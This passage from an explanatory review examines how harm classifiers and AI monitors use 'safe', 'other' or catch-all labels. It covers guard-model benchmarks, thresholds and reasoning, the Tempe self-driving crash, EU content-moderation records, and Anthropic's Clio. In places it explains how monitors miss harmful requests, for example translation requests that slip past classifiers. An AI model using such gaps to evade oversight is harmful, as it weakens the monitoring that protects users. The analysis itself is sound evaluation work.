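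*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July technical report by the company Astroware AI, applies the approach to a guard that anyone can download. Its constitution has 29 policies on harms, one of them a general catch-all, and 17 on harmless subjects. Astroware distinguishes two kinds of false alarm:

- **Boundary false alarms** are harmless prompts that resemble a named harm, such as a fire investigator's question about accelerants.
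- **Baseline false alarms** are everyday prompts that the guard flags for some incidental reason, such as an aggressive tone or unusual formatting.

Astroware made a separate set of harmless examples for each.

| Training set | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35% |
| Harmless, close to a named harm | 602,769 | 48% |
| Harmless, everyday subjects | 216,137 | 17% |

Many of the close examples come in pairs. For each narrow type of harm, a language model writes a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic, with as much shared vocabulary as possible. Terms like "accelerant" and "pour pattern" then appear in both, so the guard can't classify requests by those terms alone. Astroware also applies the same disguises, such as role-play or encoded text, to both harmful and harmless requests, so that a disguise alone doesn't signal harm.

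Across seven benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the report gives rates of 3.5% and 9.6% in one place but 4.7% and 7.7% in another. These are a company's figures for its own product. The report has no experiment that removes either set of harmless examples, so it doesn't show whether keeping two sets helps or which set helps more.

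At the small model's rates, the guard in the introduction would catch about 45 of the 50 fraud requests among its 10,000 prompts and raise about 430 false alarms, for a precision of about 10%. A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean five refusals among the same 10,000 prompts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because benchmarks contain many more difficult prompts than ordinary traffic, and Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrower range of harms.

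Astroware also argues that many of the apparent misses are errors in the benchmarks. It reviewed 1,420 failures and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong for 77% of the misses, but for only 3% of the false alarms. With corrected labels, the small model's false-negative rate drops to 3.1%. Some corrections seem right, such as relabeling "Write a plan for world domination" as safe. But the reviewers applied Astroware's own constitution and reviewed only cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so they would have missed any prompt that both wrongly labeled "safe".

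The closest thing to a test of the harmless training data is Astroware's work with translated prompts. For an early version of its guard, Astroware translated only harmful prompts. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware then translated harmless prompts as well, which reduced the problem, but the small model still flags 69% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones.

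*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes these rates partly to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 29% and 30% of the training data in those languages. I doubt this, because the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%) and for a mostly European group (27%), yet their false-positive rates are only 23% and 16%. The report also gives two rates for English: the text compares the other languages with 4.3%, but the table lists 22.1%. If the table is right, the headline rate doesn't hold on this test.

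The seven-category study gives clearer evidence that the balance of training data matters. About 68% of its training prompts had the label "safe". To keep the rarer harms from disappearing into that label, the team gave the positive examples of each category $c$ a weight of

$$w_c = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_c^-}{N_c^+}},\; 12\right)$$

where $N_c^+$ is the number of examples with the category and $N_c^-$ the number without it. A category with 1,300 examples in a collection of 97,000 gets a weight of about 8.6. When the team removed the weights from one of its smallest models, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 49% to 26%, and false alarms fell from 17% to 9%.

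The theory section described the same effect of class shares. The threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights helped the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones or just made it more likely to flag any prompt.

A guard trained on another guard's labels can also learn to miss the same harmful requests. Two of this study's datasets contain only harmful requests, yet Llama Guard labeled about 240 of those requests "safe". The team was able to relabel or drop them before training only because it knew that everything in the two datasets was harmful. Any similar mistakes in mixed datasets would have gone into training as examples of harmless text.

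### Recall at a strict false-alarm limit

A false-positive rate of 4% is too high for many services, so operators often raise the alarm threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) studied how much this reduces recall, and whether it helps to have the model reason in writing before giving a verdict.

The first method scored each text by the probability that the model's next word would be "Unsafe" instead of "Safe". The second used the model's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100. For each method, the threshold was set so that at most 1% of harmless texts raised an alarm, and the test measured the share of harmful texts that raised one at that threshold.

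| Model and score | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, word probability | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, word probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| QwQ-32B, stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning raised the Llama model's ordinary accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, so a team that compared only accuracy would have chosen the reasoning version, which does much worse at a strict limit. Even without reasoning, the model classified 60% of harmful texts as "safe".

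This happens because reasoning makes the model more certain, including when it is wrong. One harmless prompt asked for a YouTube script about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave the prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% as its reasoning moved on to scams and get-rich-quick schemes.

If a few harmless prompts get very high scores, a strict limit on false alarms can push the threshold so high that the classifier misses harmful prompts. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless prompts and the limit is 1%, or ten false alarms. If 20 of those prompts score above 99%, the threshold must also be above 99%, and a harmful prompt that scores 95% is labeled "safe".

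A different problem with stated confidence is that models tend to give the same few numbers. If 3% of harmless texts get a score of exactly 95, the threshold can only include all of them or none. With reasoning, this method caught no harmful texts on four of the nine test sets.

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of chatbot conversations, but models without reasoning still did better overall. The second was to average the scores produced with and without reasoning. They tested this on a related task, checking whether answers matched their source documents. QwQ-32B's recall on that task was 52% without reasoning, 39% with reasoning and 58% with the averaged scores.

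A 1% limit is still loose for a monitor that looks for rare events. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, a monitor that matched the best result in the table would catch only 40 of the 100 incidents and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

### Speed, cost and easy prompts

Operators also have to consider delay and cost. *BELLS-O* compares 33 systems from 17 developers, including both specialized guards and general-purpose models prompted to act as guards. The next table shows the leading systems for screening a chatbot's answers. Their detection rates don't differ significantly.

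| System | Type | Harmful answers detected | False-positive rate | Seconds per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialized | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialized | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |

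Waibl and colleagues found that specialized guards were about five times faster than general models at the median. Cost depended more on how an operator runs the model. Processing many texts together cut Qwen3Guard's cost from about 9 cents to 1 cent per thousand checks.

When a model returned no verdict, Waibl and colleagues counted the text as harmful if the model's provider had blocked it, and otherwise left the response out of the comparison. The operator of a live system still has to decide whether to let each of those texts through.

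They also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful. This added no false alarms on their data, but they had restricted the prompts to unambiguous cases, and all the harmless answers were to plainly harmless prompts. In Astroware's terms, the test measures baseline false alarms and leaves out most boundary ones. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with many borderline cases, the Qwen3Guard model of the same size had an F1 of only 69 in Astroware's comparison.

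The harmless set was also small. There were no false alarms on its 300 texts, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence).

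## Reports from deployed systems

Evidence on null categories in deployed systems comes mainly from accident investigations, records that companies file with regulators, and companies' descriptions of their own monitoring. Researchers can count how many harmful prompts a guard labels "safe" on a benchmark because the benchmark includes the correct answers, but nobody labels all the traffic in a live system this way.

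### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system still in development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

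The driving system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, or as "other" if it couldn't identify it. It then predicted the object's path from the object's past positions and from a goal, meaning what objects of that kind usually do. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the system generally assigned the goal of following the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as standing still, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's past positions.

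| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Alternating between standing still and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
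| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system tracked the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds and reported no sensor failure. But it needed at least two positions, recorded a moment apart, to detect that she was moving, and after most changes of label it had only one. It then treated her as stationary again.

When a label did last, the system predicted the wrong goal. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified the woman as a bicycle and expected her to ride along the next lane, but she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds the label went back to "other", and the system treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer to her right. Three-tenths of a second later she was fully in the car's path, and the plan no longer worked.

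A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have given the car enough time to stop. The car was traveling at about 44 mph, and a rough calculation from the system's ordinary braking limits gives a stopping distance of 42 meters. The car was about 50 meters away when the system first chose "bicycle", at 2.6 seconds, and about 22 meters away at 1.2 seconds.

### The one-second delay

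At 1.2 seconds the system recognized an emergency, but it didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. The company told investigators that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

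After the second had passed, the system could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Its design didn't allow it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was traveling at 39 mph.

Without the delay, the system could have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but by the same rough calculation this would have cut the speed at impact only to about 35 mph. The system limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A system with different limits might have slowed the car much more. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of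 the woman's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear.

### What the "other" label contributed

The system labelled the woman "other" for between 1.3 and 2.4 of the last 5.2 seconds. For the rest of that time it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, and its predictions of her path were still wrong. Removing the null category and forcing a choice among the named classes might therefore have changed little. The more serious problem was that the rest of the system assumed an unidentified object was stationary, a much stronger claim than that its class was unknown. A planner that allowed for an unknown object moving in any direction would have been safer here, though it would presumably also brake more often for harmless objects.

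A separate fault was that Uber's design didn't consider people who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB gives this as the reason the system never labeled the woman a pedestrian. Even if it had, it wouldn't have assigned her the goal of crossing the road. It could have predicted a crossing path from her speed, but only if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian.

The operator looked down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone, from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. The design relied on that person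 to catch whatever the system failed to recognize, but people tend to stop watching the road when a drive is uneventful.

### Uber's changes and the replay

Uber changed nearly all of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The updated system kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car.

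The company reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the delay. That is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because the new tests ran at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left, which would have prevented the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this version also contained other changes. The replay therefore can't show whether keeping the past positions would have been enough, or whether the system also needed the new pedestrian goal. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew about.

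The investigation shows in unusual detail how a null label can make a system ignore a hazard it has detected, but it can't establish how often this happened. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The system may have labeled many of them "other" without consequence, because the person got across in time or the operator braked. The crash record before March 2018 would not have revealed a problem with the null label. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did the test car hit a pedestrian.

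### Removals filed under a catch-all

Content moderation produces null labels on a much larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict content, and to submit the statement to a public database. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these statements as a tool for users to understand and potentially challenge decisions. The database leaves out the content itself, so the category the platform chooses is the main clue to what it removed. A catch-all category hides what kind of post it was, but it doesn't let a harmful post through, because the platform has already acted.

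*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined the first 100 days of the database, during which eight large social media platforms submitted 353 million statements. On five of them (YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Instagram), the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covered nudity, content in an unsupported language and goods the platform didn't allow, among other things. Platforms could add keywords to be more specific, but only four of the eight did. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its statements, and the keyword was always "other". The company explained that it hadn't finished matching its own categories to the database's.

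Some uses of "other" were reasonable. Facebook and Instagram gave "other" as the content type more than half the time, but always for accounts, which have no content type in the database. Pinterest gave "other" for everything. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that Pinterest was still doing so in the second half of 2025, and that it described 99.7% of the items as a "Pin". A pin can be an image or a video, and the list includes both. A total for "other" therefore combines items that fit no listed type with items that platforms failed to assign to one.

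The far higher figure for the catch-all category in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026), over 99.8% of statements, comes from a different field, which records only whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms. Nearly all statements cite the terms, but many also name a specific category. On Pinterest in 2023, for instance, the most common one was pornography.

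Reporting a removal under a platform's terms can also hide that the content was illegal. LinkedIn and Pinterest have stated that they report content under their terms even when it also breaks the law. The database has an optional field for marking such content, but among the eight platforms only Snapchat used it systematically in late 2025, for 28.9% of its removals under its terms. On the other platforms, a reader can't tell how much of the content removed under their terms was illegal.

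Analysts can also leave catch-all cases out of their results. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), a report by a US think tank, analyzed one day of statements from July 2024. The report left "scope of platform service" out of its main chart because so many platforms had chosen that category, which gave little insight into the rule at stake. Among the remaining categories, "illegal or harmful speech" was by far the most common reason for a restriction, but nobody can tell whether that holds for all removals without knowing what is in the catch-all.

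Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million statements, found that the stated grounds give little or no useful information about individual decisions. In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) judged the database against its three official objectives, which include monitoring the spread of illegal content, and concluded that it falls short.

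### Why platforms choose the catch-all

Platforms' use of the catch-all is usually attributed to a preference for vague categories, which commit them to less, but Ranucci and colleagues argue that the design of the list is also partly responsible. Any post that breaks a specific rule, such as a ban on selling weapons, also breaks the platform's terms, so both the specific category and the catch-all apply, and the platform has no guidance on which to use. The official keywords also overlap, since those under the catch-all include age restrictions and prohibited goods, which have their own categories. No category fits rules that aren't about harm, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity.

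They also had GPT-4.1 sort passages from the written policies of 31 large services into the database's categories. The model used the catch-all more than any other category, for 21.4% of its labels, although it had no legal risk to avoid. This part of the argument is weaker, because one of the researchers labeled 75 of the passages by hand and agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels, so the model was clearly overusing the category. The 21.4% also comes from policy documents, so the share of actual removals could be quite different.

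The list changed on July 1, 2025, to match new EU templates for transparency reports. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, "scope of platform service" became "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The list also gained categories for cyber violence and consumer information, and lost "pornography or sexualized content". The keywords for adult sexual material and nudity now belong to the catch-all, so removals that Pinterest used to file under pornography probably count as "other". If the catch-all's share has risen since July 2025, the new list could explain the rise even if platforms remove the same content and report it just as carefully.

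Trujillo and colleagues found that many of the earlier problems remained after the change. The totals don't always agree either. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported that it had removed user content on its own initiative about 30 million times for breaking its terms, while the database contained about 170,000 such removals.

### The miss rates that platforms report

The new templates do require platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. These figures bear directly on null labels, because the miss rate is 100% minus recall. The next table shows the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The last column is calculated from the other three.

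| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
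| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The calculation works as follows. Let $b$ be the share of violations among the items tested, and write $A$, $P$ and $R$ for accuracy, precision and recall. Misses make up $(1-R)\,b$ of all items, and false alarms make up $R\,b\,(1-P)/P$. Together they account for every error, which is $1-A$ of the items, so

$$b = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,\dfrac{1-P}{P}}$$

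YouTube's automated systems missed 99.85% of violations and were still 98.9% accurate, because almost all the items were harmless.

The implied shares also suggest that the recall figures aren't comparable. If 96% of the items in TikTok's test were violations, they can't have been a random sample of ordinary posts. TikTok most likely tested its systems on items that a classifier, a user or a moderator had already flagged. Such a test leaves out most unflagged posts, where the missed violations would be. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, whose figures imply a realistic base rate, also report the lowest recall.

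This reasoning assumes that each platform calculated its three figures on the same items. Snapchat can't have, because no set of items could produce all three of its figures, and other platforms may have averaged results across countries or languages. YouTube's recall is so low that it may reflect an unusual definition of a miss. But a platform that reports 94% recall without saying how it chose the items reveals very little about its null labels.

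### Grouping conversations without a list

A laboratory can group conversations by similarity and then decide what the groups contain, instead of checking each conversation against a fixed list of harms. Anthropic described a tool like this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarizes each conversation, the tool groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts can then look through the groups without reading individual conversations.

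Anthropic gave examples of errors in both directions. Its classifiers sometimes failed to flag harmful content when a user asked for a translation, and Clio identified these conversations. The classifiers also wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat.

Clio also led the company to a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that labeled each one harmless was arguably right. Because the abuse was visible only across accounts, better labels for individual conversations wouldn't have revealed it.

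Examples like these show that grouping can find harms that a fixed list misses, but they don't give a miss rate. Grouping finds a harm only if it occurs often enough to form a group and an analyst recognizes it from a short description. A single request for help with a weapon, worded like a chemistry question, would probably end up in a large group of chemistry questions. Estimating how much harm is labeled "no issue" would still require a large random audit of the kind described in the theory section.

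### Why misses seldom become case reports

False alarms draw complaints, but a miss becomes a case report only if it causes visible harm, the system kept a record, and someone with access to that record traces the harm back to the label. The Tempe crash met all three conditions because a person died on a public road, the car had stored its labels several times a second, and a federal agency could demand the data.

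Few misses by a content classifier or an AI monitor would meet these conditions. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 false alarms in a month and misses 100 real cases. If one person in 20 complains about a false alarm, the company receives 50 complaints. If someone traces one miss in 100 back to the monitor, it receives one report. From these reports, the company would conclude that false alarms outnumber misses by 50 to 1, when the real ratio is 10 to 1. It might then loosen the monitor, which would reduce complaints but add misses, most of which would go unreported.

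Public records have the same bias. The EU's database holds billions of statements, each describing content that a platform decided to restrict. If a classifier passed a harmful post and nobody objected, the post isn't in the database under any category, including "other".
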